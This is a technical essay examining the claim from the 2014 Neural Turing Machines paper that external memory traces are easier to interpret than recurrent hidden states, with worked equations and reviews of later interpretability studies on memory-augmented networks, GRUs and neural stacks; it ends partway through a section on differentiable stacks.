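# Is a neural network's external memory easier to interpret than its hidden recurrent state?

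## What the claim says and what would make it true

A neural network that takes in a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a sentence, must carry information from early items to later ones. A recurrent neural network carries it in its hidden state, a vector of activations that it recomputes at every step. A memory-augmented neural network can also store information in an external memory, a set of numbered slots that it writes to and reads from by explicit operations, much as a processor uses RAM. The slots seem easier to interpret than the hidden state, because each one has an address and a log can show when the network used it.

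Graves, Wayne and Danihelka make this claim in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), which describes a network with external memory that they built at Google DeepMind. They write that if the memory is operated by a feedforward network, which keeps no activations from one step to the next, the pattern of reads and writes is "usually easier to interpret than the internal state of an RNN" (a recurrent neural network), and that this often makes the whole system more transparent.

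"Usually" and "often" make this a claim about most cases, so one illegible memory or one readable hidden state would not refute it. Graves and colleagues do not define or measure interpretability, and none of their experiments compares how well people can understand a memory record and a hidden state. They did study plots of their networks' memory use, and the claim reads like an impression they formed from those plots.

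The idea persists in recent work. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, says that explicit memory improves interpretability. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between a fixed-size state, whose contents are implicit, and an external store with separate entries. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) is more careful. It replaces one opaque component of a language model with an explicit memory that people can inspect, but says it does not aim to make the whole model transparent.

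### Hidden state, controller and memory

The recurrent update fits on one line:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $f$ is a learned function that is the same at every step. Whatever the network retains of its first hundred inputs is somewhere in $h_{100}$. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell. For each number in the cell, learned gates set how much of the old value to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on as $h_t$. Le (2019) explains in *Memory and attention in deep learning* that when the gate controlling how much to keep stays close to 1, old values survive for many steps, which makes long-range dependencies easier to learn than in a plain recurrent network.

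In a Neural Turing machine, a neural network called the controller takes the input, issues instructions to the memory and produces the output. The memory is a matrix $M_t$ whose rows are the slots. An instruction about where to read or write takes the form of a weighting: one non-negative number per slot, all of them summing to 1. A read returns the weighted sum of the slots, the read vector:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

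A write first erases and then adds:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \circ \left(1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\right) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

The erase vector $e_t$ has entries between 0 and 1, the add vector $a_t$ holds the new material, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. Graves and colleagues chose operations that act on every slot a little, rather than on exactly one as a computer's do, because they are differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system.

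Take a memory of three slots with two numbers in each: slot 1 holds (4, 0), slot 2 holds (1, 3) and slot 3 holds (0, 2). A read with the weighting (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) returns

$$0.1\,(4, 0) + 0.8\,(1, 3) + 0.1\,(0, 2) = (1.2,\ 2.6)$$

which is mostly slot 2 and equal to none of the three. Now the controller writes with the weighting (0, 0.9, 0.1), the erase vector (1, 0) and the add vector (5, 0). Slot 1 stays as it was. In slot 2 the first number drops from 1 to 0.1 and then rises by 4.5 to 4.6, while the second number, which the erase vector spares, remains 3. Slot 3 goes from (0, 2) to (0.5, 2).

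The memory trace is the log of these operations over time, with their positions, strengths and contents. For this step, it would correctly show a write to slot 2. But half of what slot 2 now contains comes from an earlier write, and a little of the new content went into a neighboring slot. Sharper weightings would keep the new content out of the neighboring slot, but slot 2 would still contain the older content.

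### The argument for a feedforward controller

Controllers come in two sorts, and the difference between them is a single term. Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, write them side by side. A feedforward controller computes its activations from the current input and the last read vector:

$$h_t = \varphi(W_{x} x_t + W_{r} r_{t-1} + b)$$

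A simple recurrent controller also receives its own previous activations:

$$h_t = \varphi(W_{x} x_t + W_{r} r_{t-1} + W_{h} h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned, and $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Without the term $W_h h_{t-1}$, the controller has no memory of its own, so given the same input and read vector, it computes the same activations at step 5 and step 500.

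Suppose the output at step 40 depends on the input at step 3. A feedforward controller keeps no activations from one step to the next, so the memory must have carried the information. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) state this premise in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, where they say that the feedforward controller has to rely on the explicit memory because it has no other. Every write to the memory and every read from it has a time and an address. Someone with the memory trace can therefore see which slots the network read at step 40 and find the steps that wrote to them. A recurrent network's hidden state can't be traced this way, because any number in $h_t$ may depend on every number in $h_{t-1}$, and the network uses all of them at every step.

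The argument for external memory is good, but it slightly understates how interpretable hidden states are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a long history of progress in interpreting them. In 1991 Elman reduced the hidden states of a simple recurrent network to a few principal dimensions and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. Other researchers in the 1990s extracted finite-state automata, small machines with explicit states and transitions, from trained recurrent networks. In 2015 and 2016 two groups inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line.

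The comparison in the 2014 sentence is also slightly uneven, because it sets how a network accesses its external memory against what a hidden state contains. An LSTM has a kind of access record too. Its gates specify, for each number in the cell, how much the network kept and how much it added at each step, and Graves and colleagues took the idea of erasing and adding from those gates. With sharp weightings, a network leaves most slots of an external memory untouched at most steps, so a read of slot 17 narrows down where to look. An LSTM lacks this selectivity because its gates apply to the whole cell at every step.

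### What the memory shares with a hidden state

Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, point out that the whole architecture is recurrent even when the controller is feedforward, because the contents of the memory persist. Packing those contents into one long vector $h_t$ would get most of the way back to the recurrent update. The memory in the original experiments had 128 slots of 20 numbers, or 2,560 in all. The plain LSTM used for comparison on the simplest task had three layers of 256 units, or 1,536 numbers counting both hidden and cell states. By that count, the network that was supposed to be easier to interpret had more state to explain.

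Graves and colleagues point out that a feedforward controller can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing the same memory slot at every step. The slot then serves as the network's recurrent state, so external memory and hidden state are no longer distinct. The memory trace would be easy to read, a straight line at one address, but it would contain no information about what the network was doing.

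Slot contents are also not the only thing that persists. To form a weighting, each head (the paper's word for a reading or writing mechanism) first compares a key vector from the controller with the contents of every slot, which gives a content-based weighting $w^c_t$. It then blends this with its own weighting from the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

The gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. After the gate is applied, the head can shift the resulting weighting by a slot or so and sharpen it. When the gate is near 0, the head moves relative to its last position, so the position itself stores information. For example, if a read head advances one slot per input, its arrival at the tenth slot records that there have been ten inputs, even though the number ten was never written to memory. The last read vector also persists, since the controller receives it at the next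 step. All of these need starting values in a Neural Turing Machine, and Collier and Beel learn the initial weightings and read vectors during training.

This does not refute the argument, because a log can include weightings and read vectors, but successive snapshots of the slots alone are not enough. The premise that everything must pass through the memory is true of the whole memory system, including the heads.

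The contents of the slots pose a harder problem. The controller produces the add vector using learned weights, and training rewards correct outputs, not a code that people can read. One could reorder the 20 positions in every slot, flip the signs of half of them, and adjust the controller's weights to match. The network would behave exactly the same, though the numbers in its memory would look quite different. So an investigator can use an address to find a vector, but interpreting that vector is much the same problem as interpreting a piece of hidden state.

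### Five meanings of "easier to interpret"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, a person's ability to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, where each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. A Neural Turing Machine is not simulatable, because even the smallest of the 2014 networks with a feedforward controller had 14,656 parameters. It might be partly decomposable. Five narrower meanings are more useful for comparing a memory with a hidden state.

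*Location* means that we can see where the network keeps a piece of information. External memory has the advantage almost by construction, at least while the weightings are sharp, because the log records the address of each write. A neuron that tracks open brackets has just as definite a location, but researchers had to search for it.

*Decoding* means that we can tell what the information is. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a chosen fact from activations or slot contents. Probes work on both, and nothing in the 2014 argument implies that they should work better on slots. A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can recover and what affects the answer in image-processing networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes accurately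 recovered the count from certain activations, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer although probes found little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and discovered that the probe's accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task.

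*Completeness* means that the record includes everything that carried information to the output. With a feedforward controller, information can bypass the external memory only by passing from the current input to the output. A recurrent controller adds a much wider bypass because it can hold information between steps in its activations, which Graves and colleagues compare to a processor's registers. This is why the 2014 sentence specifies a feedforward controller. Taguchi and Tsuruoka saw partly correct output from a network that never read the slots it had written, and Gulcehre and colleagues needed special training to make recurrent controllers use the memory. Read strictly, the 2014 sentence's argument supports location and completeness, but completeness only for information carried across time, because the record leaves out what the controller computes within a single step.

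*Faithfulness* means that the record reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. A memory trace can be unfaithful even though the reads and writes in it really happened. For example, a controller can read slot 7 with a weight of 0.95 and then multiply the result by something close to zero. The read then has almost no effect on the output, so it is false to say that the answer came from slot 7.

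To find this out, researchers have to intervene by changing or deleting the contents of slot 7 and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. However, no single check is decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess it only through proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models.

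*Prediction* means that a person can use the record to anticipate what the network will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one test, forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. They also explain why an explanation's usefulness to people is no evidence that it is faithful. For example, a system might highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust it and do better at their task, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The converse failure matters more for memory traces. A record can be complete and faithful but too large for a person to use, because it consists of 128 weights per head at each of several hundred steps.

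### What a feedforward controller costs

The drawback of a feedforward controller, according to Graves and colleagues, is that it cannot retain what it read earlier, so the number of heads limits what it can compute in one step. It can transform a single stored vector with one read head, or combine a pair with two. A recurrent controller avoids this limit by keeping earlier read vectors in its own activations.

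The limit on how many vectors a feedforward controller can read at each step should hurt its performance on sorting, which requires comparisons between stored items. Graves and colleagues needed eight parallel heads to get the best sorting performance from a feedforward controller, and used five with an LSTM. Taguchi and Tsuruoka gave each type of controller four read heads on a sorting task and found that the feedforward version got an average of 11.2% of output bits wrong, against 7.5% for the LSTM. On copying, where reading one vector at a time is enough, the feedforward version solved the task perfectly in all ten training runs and the LSTM version in three. Extra heads relieve the bottleneck but make the memory trace harder to interpret. With eight heads, a person studying the trace must follow eight read weightings at each step and still guess how the controller combines the results.

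Feedforward controllers can also be harder to train. Gulcehre and colleagues tested feedforward and recurrent controllers on bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories with questions, and trained the feedforward ones four times as long for this reason. With ordinary blurred addressing, the feedforward controller had an average error of 12.81%, against 29.51% for a recurrent controller that addressed the memory once per step. They then made each read and write touch exactly one slot, which should give the cleanest memory trace. The recurrent controller's error fell slightly, to 27.93%, but the feedforward controller's rose to 68.30%. Introducing single-slot operations gradually during training reduced the feedforward controller's error only to 37.79%.

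## Neural Turing machines: algorithms read off memory plots

Graves and colleagues trained Neural Turing Machines on five small tasks and published a picture of the memory in use for each. Their claim about interpretability rests on these pictures. They are mainly plots of weightings, with time on one axis, memory slots on the other, and a bright spot wherever a head is focused.

### Four stages of addressing

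The first stage is the content match between the controller's key vector $k_t$ and every slot. A positive number $\beta_t$, the key strength, sets how sharply the head favors the best match:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_t\, K[k_t, M_t(i)]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_t\, K[k_t, M_t(j)]\right)}$$

$K$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose there are five slots, and the key matches slot 3 exactly but is at right angles to the rest. With a key strength of 1, slot 3 gets a weight of 0.40 and the other four get 0.15 each. Raising the key strength to 5 increases slot 3's weight to 0.97.

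Next, the gate $g_t$ blends the result with the head's previous weighting to give $w^g_t$.

The head then shifts the result. The controller produces a shift weighting $s_t$, which says how much of the focus should move by each permitted distance, for example one slot back, none, or one slot forward:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

The slots form a ring, so a head that moves past the last slot arrives at the first. Shifting tends to blur the head's focus. If a head sits on exactly one slot and the shift weighting is 0.1 back, 0.8 staying and 0.1 forward, the new weighting covers three slots. A second identical shift spreads it over five and leaves 0.66 of the weight on the original slot.

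Sharpening counteracts the blur. The head raises each weight to a power $\gamma_t$, which is at least 1, and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so each final weight is proportional to the old one raised to that power:

$$w_t(i) \propto \tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}$$

With $\gamma_t = 2$, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become roughly 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

A head can therefore find a slot by its contents, find a slot that way and then step to a neighbor, or move from its previous slot. A plot of weightings shows only where the head ended up. If it was on slot 40 and is now on slot 41, it may have shifted by one, or its key may have matched the contents of slot 41. To tell which happened, a reader also needs a log of the keys and gates.

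### Copying and counting

In the copying task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors, followed by a delimiter that marks the end. It must then output the whole sequence with no further input. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and tested on lengths of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120.

The plot for this task is very clear. Each weighting is a single bright point that moves by one slot per step. During output, the read head visits the same slots in the same order as the write head, and the vectors it reads match those the network added. The authors summarized this as a short program: go to a starting slot; write each input and advance by one until the delimiter arrives; return to the start; then read, output and advance. The network returns to the start by matching content and makes its other moves by shifting.

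We can use the program to predict behavior that the plot doesn't show. A network that writes each vector to a new slot should fail once it runs out of slots, and Graves and colleagues report that the limit was indeed the memory's size, 128 slots. The plain LSTM they trained for comparison deteriorated quickly on sequences longer than 20 vectors.

However, the program does not explain the network's worst error. At length 120, the network output one vector twice, which pushed everything after it one place back. Nothing in the program would produce a duplicate, so it describes what the network usually does but not what went wrong here. The error does not seem inherent in the design. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, trained a network with a feedforward controller on the same range of lengths and tested it on 10,000 sequences of each length. At length 120, only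 36 sequences had an error, and each error was a single wrong bit.

In the repeat copy task, the network receives a sequence and a number, and must output the sequence that many times and then emit an end marker. Training used sequences of up to ten vectors, repeated up to ten times. The plot shows the read head repeatedly passing over the same slots, with what looks like a brief visit to an intermediate slot before each return to the start. Graves and colleagues compare this slot to a "goto" statement. When they asked for more repetitions than in training, the network kept copying fairly accurately but failed to track the number of repetitions, emitting the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

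They blame the format of the repeat number, which the network received as a single scaled value, but they do not say where the network stored its count. The plot shows the loop clearly, but the loop counter, which is the part that failed, could be in the slots, in the position of a head or, if the controller was an LSTM, in its hidden state. In Aleš's results on this task, with 20 repetitions, sequences of 20 vectors came out with at least one wrong bit in 104 of 10,000 cases, but sequences of 10 vectors did so in 4,418. A program that just reads the list as often as necessary would not explain why the shorter lists failed about forty times as often.

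### Associative recall

In associative recall, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors and preceded by a delimiter. It then receives one of the items again and must output the item that followed it in the list. Training lists had two to six items.

The published trace comes from a test in which the query was the second item. During output, the read head went straight to the three slots containing the third item. This at first puzzled Graves and colleagues, since nothing in the query indicates where that item is. The write weightings showed that the network also wrote to memory when it received a delimiter, using a different vector each time. They then found that the key the network used after the query matched the vector it had written at the delimiter following the second item.

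From this they inferred an algorithm. At each delimiter, the controller writes a compressed code for the item that just ended. When the query arrives, the controller computes the same code again, uses content-based lookup to find the slot that contains it, and shifts by one slot to reach the start of the next item. Discovering this required an address, a stored vector and a key.

But this trace does not illustrate the claim about feedforward controllers well, because the network had an LSTM controller with a single head. To write the code, the controller must combine three vectors that arrived at different steps. By the time the delimiter arrives, none of them is in the input, and one head returns only one read vector. So the controller most likely assembles the code in its hidden state, and the memory trace shows only the completed code. The version with a feedforward controller learned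 the task faster and was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items, but it used four heads, and Graves and colleagues do not show its trace.

They also did not determine how the code represents an item. An item has 18 bits and a slot holds 20 numbers, so the code might preserve the whole item. It might instead be more like a hash, with just enough information to tell six items apart. With a hash, two different items could occasionally get nearly the same code, and the network would then return the wrong successor.

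Swapping the codes for items 2 and 4 in memory just before the query could test the rest of the account. If the inferred algorithm is right, a query with item 2 should now lead the head to the slot after item 4's original slot, and the network should output item 5 instead of item 3. Graves and colleagues report no such test.

### Prediction and sorting

The most useful plot comes from a prediction task. The network sees 200 bits, one at a time, and predicts each next bit. The probability of a 1 depends on the previous five bits, according to a table of 32 probabilities that changes with every sequence. The best possible prediction after a context that has so far led to $N_1$ ones and $N_0$ zeros is

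$$P(1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

so after three ones and one zero it is 0.7. The plot shows that whenever a context recurs, the read head returns to the same slot and the write head visits it one step later. Graves and colleagues take this to mean that the network keeps a tally for each context. They are less sure what form the tally takes. The writes grow fainter each time a context recurs, which might mean that the slot stores a ratio instead of two counts.

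At one point, the network made a clearly bad prediction. The plot gives a specific explanation, which is that the read head seems to have gone to the slot for 01111 when the context was 01101. For the LSTM's errors on the same sequence, the authors could only speculate that it was forgetting early observations. This is the best evidence in the paper that a memory trace is useful, though they did not look inside the LSTM to see whether its errors had an equally specific cause.

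For sorting, the network receives 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and must output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order of priority. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would learn a binary heap sort, a standard algorithm that arranges items in a tree. The memory plot suggested that it learned a simpler method, using each vector's priority to choose where to write it and then reading the locations in sequence. To check this, they fitted a linear function of priority to the observed write locations, and the fitted locations closely matched the observed ones.

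This goes further than inspecting a plot, because the fit could have failed. But it doesn't explain how the network keeps two vectors apart when their priorities point to the same slot. If the network spread priorities evenly over all 128 slots, a list of 20 would contain one or two such pairs on average (there are 190 pairs, each with a 1 in 128 chance). Both versions of the network had several heads, and the paper does not specify which version the plot shows or how its heads divided the work.

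### When the state is in the head's position

Unlike the networks in these examples, the one in Deleu and Dureau's *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016) kept the interesting information mostly in the position of its read head rather than in the slots. The network had a feedforward controller and was trained to recognize balanced strings of parentheses, using strings shorter than 12 characters. It wrote almost nothing to memory. Its read head moved one way for each opening parenthesis and the other way for each closing one, so the head's position recorded how many were still open. The network kept working on strings up to 20 times longer than those in training, until the head began to run out of slots.

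A plot of the read weightings shows this immediately, but it does not show how the head's position affects the output. The controller receives only the read vector, not the position, so the slots must have differed, through their starting values or those faint writes. The network also remembered that a string had gone wrong. For example, the string ")(" brings the head back to where it started, yet the network must reject it. Deleu and Dureau note this memory for violations in a network without a recurrent controller, but they do not locate it.

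### The comparison that the 2014 paper lacks

Each of the 2014 plots for copying and associative recall shows a single test sequence, and the plots don't show whether another training run would learn the same algorithm. That was hard to investigate for years because, as Collier and Beel note, Graves and colleagues released no code and several attempts to rebuild the network were unstable. Collier and Beel's own version solved copying, repeat copy and associative recall, with ten training runs for each, but it had an LSTM controller, and they compared learning speeds rather than memory use.

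More importantly, the 2014 paper contains no comparable inspection of the plain LSTM's hidden state. It shows only the LSTM's outputs and errors, so it illustrates its claim without testing it.

Ten years later, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) tried to interpret hidden recurrent states in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), simpler relatives of the LSTM with a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The hidden states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

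The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own part of the hidden state. To test this, they ran the network on two sequences, transplanted the supposed part for some positions from one hidden state to the other, and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. They had to learn which parts to transplant, because a position need not correspond to particular neurons. The transplants worked 91% of the time with 512 numbers and every time in the largest network. In that network, the gates also closed at different times for different groups of neurons, so that each group froze one input and in effect served as a slot inside the hidden state.

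With 256 numbers, the success rate fell to 18%, and in the smallest networks the method failed completely. A second guess, that the network stored pairs of neighboring symbols, explained the medium-sized networks but not those with 64 numbers or fewer. The smaller networks stored every symbol in the same space and marked its position by size. The first symbol might have a magnitude of 1, the next 0.1 and the next 0.01. The network outputs the largest symbol, receives it as the next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In the network with 64 numbers, edits based on it changed the intended symbol 87% of the time, against 1% for edits based on pairs. Ordinary probes that tried to decode the whole sequence at once failed.

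The tasks are not identical, since the GRU's sequences were shorter and it received its own outputs while repeating them, which the onion mechanism depends on. The comparison still supports part of the 2014 claim. A plot showed where the Neural Turing Machine stored each vector, while finding this out for the GRU took three hypotheses and a learned search, and the answer depended on the size of the network. But the evidence for what the GRU does is stronger, because Csordás and colleagues changed the stored information and predicted the result.

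### From one plot to 500 runs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, complained that earlier work on external memory stopped at guessing a strategy from a plot of a single case. They instead run the trained network on 500 inputs of the same form, average its memory operations, and use the averages to write a strategy as pseudocode that specifies what each slot should contain at each step. To check it, they collect the contents of one slot at one step from all 500 runs, label each vector with the value the pseudocode predicts, and plot the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that near neighbors tend to stay together. They count the strategy as reasonable if vectors with the same label form compact clusters.

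They applied this to a Neural Turing Machine and to a network whose memory is a stack, where items are added and removed at the top. Both had LSTM controllers, so the argument that everything must pass through the memory applies to neither.

One task was to output a sequence of binary vectors in reverse. Wang and colleagues trained on up to five vectors and tested on up to ten, and both networks generalized beyond the training lengths. The inferred strategy for the stack is to push every input, then repeatedly output the top item and remove it. The Neural Turing Machine had 20 slots and appeared to start writing at slot 17. With five inputs, it would fill slots 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1, then read them back in the order 1, 0, 19, 18, 17.

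Labeling the vectors by input makes this claim testable. After the second input, the vectors in slot 18 clustered cleanly by the second input but not by the first. This rules out an off-by-one strategy, a detail that a person reading a plot could easily get wrong.

Wang and colleagues summarize each weighting by its expected address, the average slot number weighted by focus. This average can land on a slot the head does not touch. A head split evenly between slots 3 and 7, for example, has an expected address of 5. Because the slots form a ring, 19 and 0 are neighbors, but a head split evenly between them has an expected address of 9.5. A smooth line in a plot of expected addresses is therefore good evidence of orderly movement only if the individual weightings are sharp.

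### An arithmetic strategy, worked through

The harder task was arithmetic without parentheses. The numbers run from 1 to 9, "/" means modulo (the remainder after division), and `*` and `/` take priority over `+` and `-`. Every intermediate result is reduced modulo 10, so the answer is always a single digit. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on expressions with up to 14 low-priority operators and tested them on expressions with up to 20. Only the stack network stayed accurate as the expressions got longer.

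Its averaged push and pop operations followed a regular pattern, with the stack emptying at each `+` or `-`. This was not enough for Wang and colleagues to guess the strategy, so they also plotted the average contents of the stack, showing only 3 of the 100 numbers in each item. The pseudocode they arrived at uses the stack and five variables inside the controller:

- $l_0$ is the running total, and $l_0'$ is the total before the current term.
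- $l_1$ is the value of the current term, such as `6*3`.
- $p_0$ is the latest low-priority operator, and $p_1$ is the high-priority operator read from the stack.

At a `+` or `-`, the controller stores the operator in $p_0$ and empties the stack. At a `*` or `/`, it resets the total to $l_0'$, because the current term is not finished, and pushes the term together with the operator. At a number, it reads the top of the stack. If that holds a term and an operator, it applies them to the new number. Otherwise, the number starts a new term. The controller then saves the old total in $l_0'$, computes a new one, empties the stack and pushes the new total.

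For `8+6*3/2-4`, the steps are:

| Input | Current term $l_1$ | Earlier total $l_0'$ | Running total $l_0$ | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `8` | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| `+` | 8 | 0 | 8 | empty |
| `6` | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| `*` | 6 | 8 | 8 | (6, `*`), 4 |
| `3` | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| `/` | 8 | 8 | 8 | (8, `/`), 6 |
| `2` | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `-` | 0 | 8 | 8 | empty |
| `4` | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

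After `8+6` the total is 14, which becomes 4. The `*` then means that 6 must be multiplied before it is added, so the total goes back to 8. The term is now 6 × 3 = 18, which becomes 8, and 8 modulo 2 is 0. The answer is 8 + 0 − 4 = 4.

In the table, the strategy pushes the running total after every number but never reads it back, because the next operator either removes it or covers it. When the controller reads the stack, it gets a term that it already has in $l_1$ and an operator that arrived one step earlier. Without the stack, the controller could store that operator in $p_1$, clear it at the next `+` or `-`, and get the same answers. The stack is therefore almost redundant in the pseudocode, which cannot explain why the network with a stack generalized and the plain LSTM did not.

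The pseudocode also treats each calculation as a single step. It specifies that the controller turns 6, `*` and 3 into 8, but not how the network does it. A memory trace contains at most the operands and the result, so researchers study the calculation separately, by analyzing weights and activations. Earlier work found that a small transformer did modular addition with a Fourier-based algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) followed it by examining how recurrent networks do the same task.

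### How much the clusters prove

Wang and colleagues checked two of the predicted stack contents. After `8+6`, the top items formed clusters when labeled with the total, but not when labeled with the second number alone. After the next operator, the top items formed clusters when labeled with the term and the operator. The researchers report no similar check on any of the five variables in the controller, where most of the pseudocode's computation happens.

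A t-SNE plot cannot show how distinct the stored values are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data whose clusters are strongly separated or barely separated at all, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Adding a constant also preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps its nearest neighbors. Since Wang and colleagues also took their labels from the pseudocode, not from the plot, coherent labels are still evidence that a slot contains the predicted information.

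A more basic problem is that some clusters might appear without any learned strategy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the reversal task, what an untrained network writes also depends on its latest input, so its slots might well cluster by that input too. Making the same plots for an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from training. This objection is weaker for the arithmetic result, since we wouldn't expect a random network to give `8+6` and `9-5` similar codes.

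Researchers had already done better with a hidden state in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). They trained GRUs on sums and differences with parentheses and wrote down two strategies the networks might use. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, while a cumulative one keeps a running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. After reading the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive strategy should hold −1 and the cumulative one 6. The researchers trained simple linear probes to recover each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden state. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between recovered and predicted values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.

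This gives a number and compares two explanations of the same network. It also exposed a flaw in the better explanation, the cumulative strategy, which fitted poorly when the brackets nested to the right. Wang and colleagues chose a different design because reducing results modulo 10 gave them many examples of each intermediate value. But using an external memory did not prevent them from also using probes and testing a rival strategy.

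Both studies are correlational, which leaves the stack network's algorithm uncertain. Its controller receives the top of the stack as an input at the next step, so the network could be reading its running total from there instead of keeping it in the hidden state as the pseudocode describes. The clusters would look the same either way. Wang and colleagues did not try replacing the total stored on the stack after `8+6` with one from another run. The final answer should stay the same if the pseudocode is right and change if the network reads the total from the stack.

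## Neural stacks with and without a recurrent controller

The arithmetic network's algorithm was uncertain because its LSTM controller had its own memory. If the controller has no hidden state, the stack is the only memory. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) trained networks with the same kind of stack and either a feedforward or a recurrent controller. This comes closest to a controlled test of the 2014 claim's condition that the controller be feedforward.

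### How a differentiable stack works

An ordinary stack either pushes an item or doesn't, which gives gradient descent nothing to adjust. Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, made the operations gradual by giving each item a strength between 0 and 1, the degree to which it is on the stack. At step $t$ the controller issues a vector $v_t$, a push strength $d_t$ and a pop strength $u_t$. The stack first pops, removing a total strength of $u_t$ from the top downward, and then adds $v_t$ with strength $d_t$. For an item pushed at an earlier step $i$, the new strength is

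$$s_t(i) = \max\Big(0,\ s_{t-1}(i) - \max\big(0,\ u_t - \textstyle\sum_{j=i+1}^{t-1} s_{t-1}(j)\big)\Big)$$

The inner maximum is whatever pop strength remains after the items above have absorbed their part. Reading also starts at the top, and takes items until their strengths add up to 1:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \min\Big(s_t(i),\ \max\big(0,\ 1 - \textstyle\sum_{j=i+1}^{t} s_t(j)\big)\Big)\, v_i$$

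Suppose the controller pushes three vectors, A, B and C:

| Step | Pop strength | Push | Strengths afterwards | Read vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A at 0.9 | A 0.9 | 0.9 A |
| 2 | 0.2 | B at 0.6 | A 0.7, B 0.6 | 0.6 B + 0.4 A |
| 3 | 0.8 | C at 0.7 | A 0.5, B 0, C 0.7 | 0.7 C + 0.3 A |

At step 3, the pop removes all 0.6 of B and then 0.2 of A. The read then takes 0.7 of C and, because none of B is left, takes the remaining 0.3 from A.

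The vectors on this stack never change. Each comes from exactly one step, and the strengths give its exact share of each read. This makes information easier to locate than in a Neural Turing Machine, where a slot can hold a mixture of several writes.

Some differentiable stacks lack this property. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) compute what the stack would contain after a push and after a pop, then average the two results position by position, which blends neighboring items. Their networks still produced a readable trace. In their simplest experiments, they set the recurrent weights to zero to isolate what the stack could do, so the controller was in effect feedforward. One trace shows a network with two stacks predicting a sequence of six a's followed by twelve b's. The first stack pushes for each a and pops for each b.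 The second pushes for each a, keeps pushing during the b's until the first stack is empty, and then pops.

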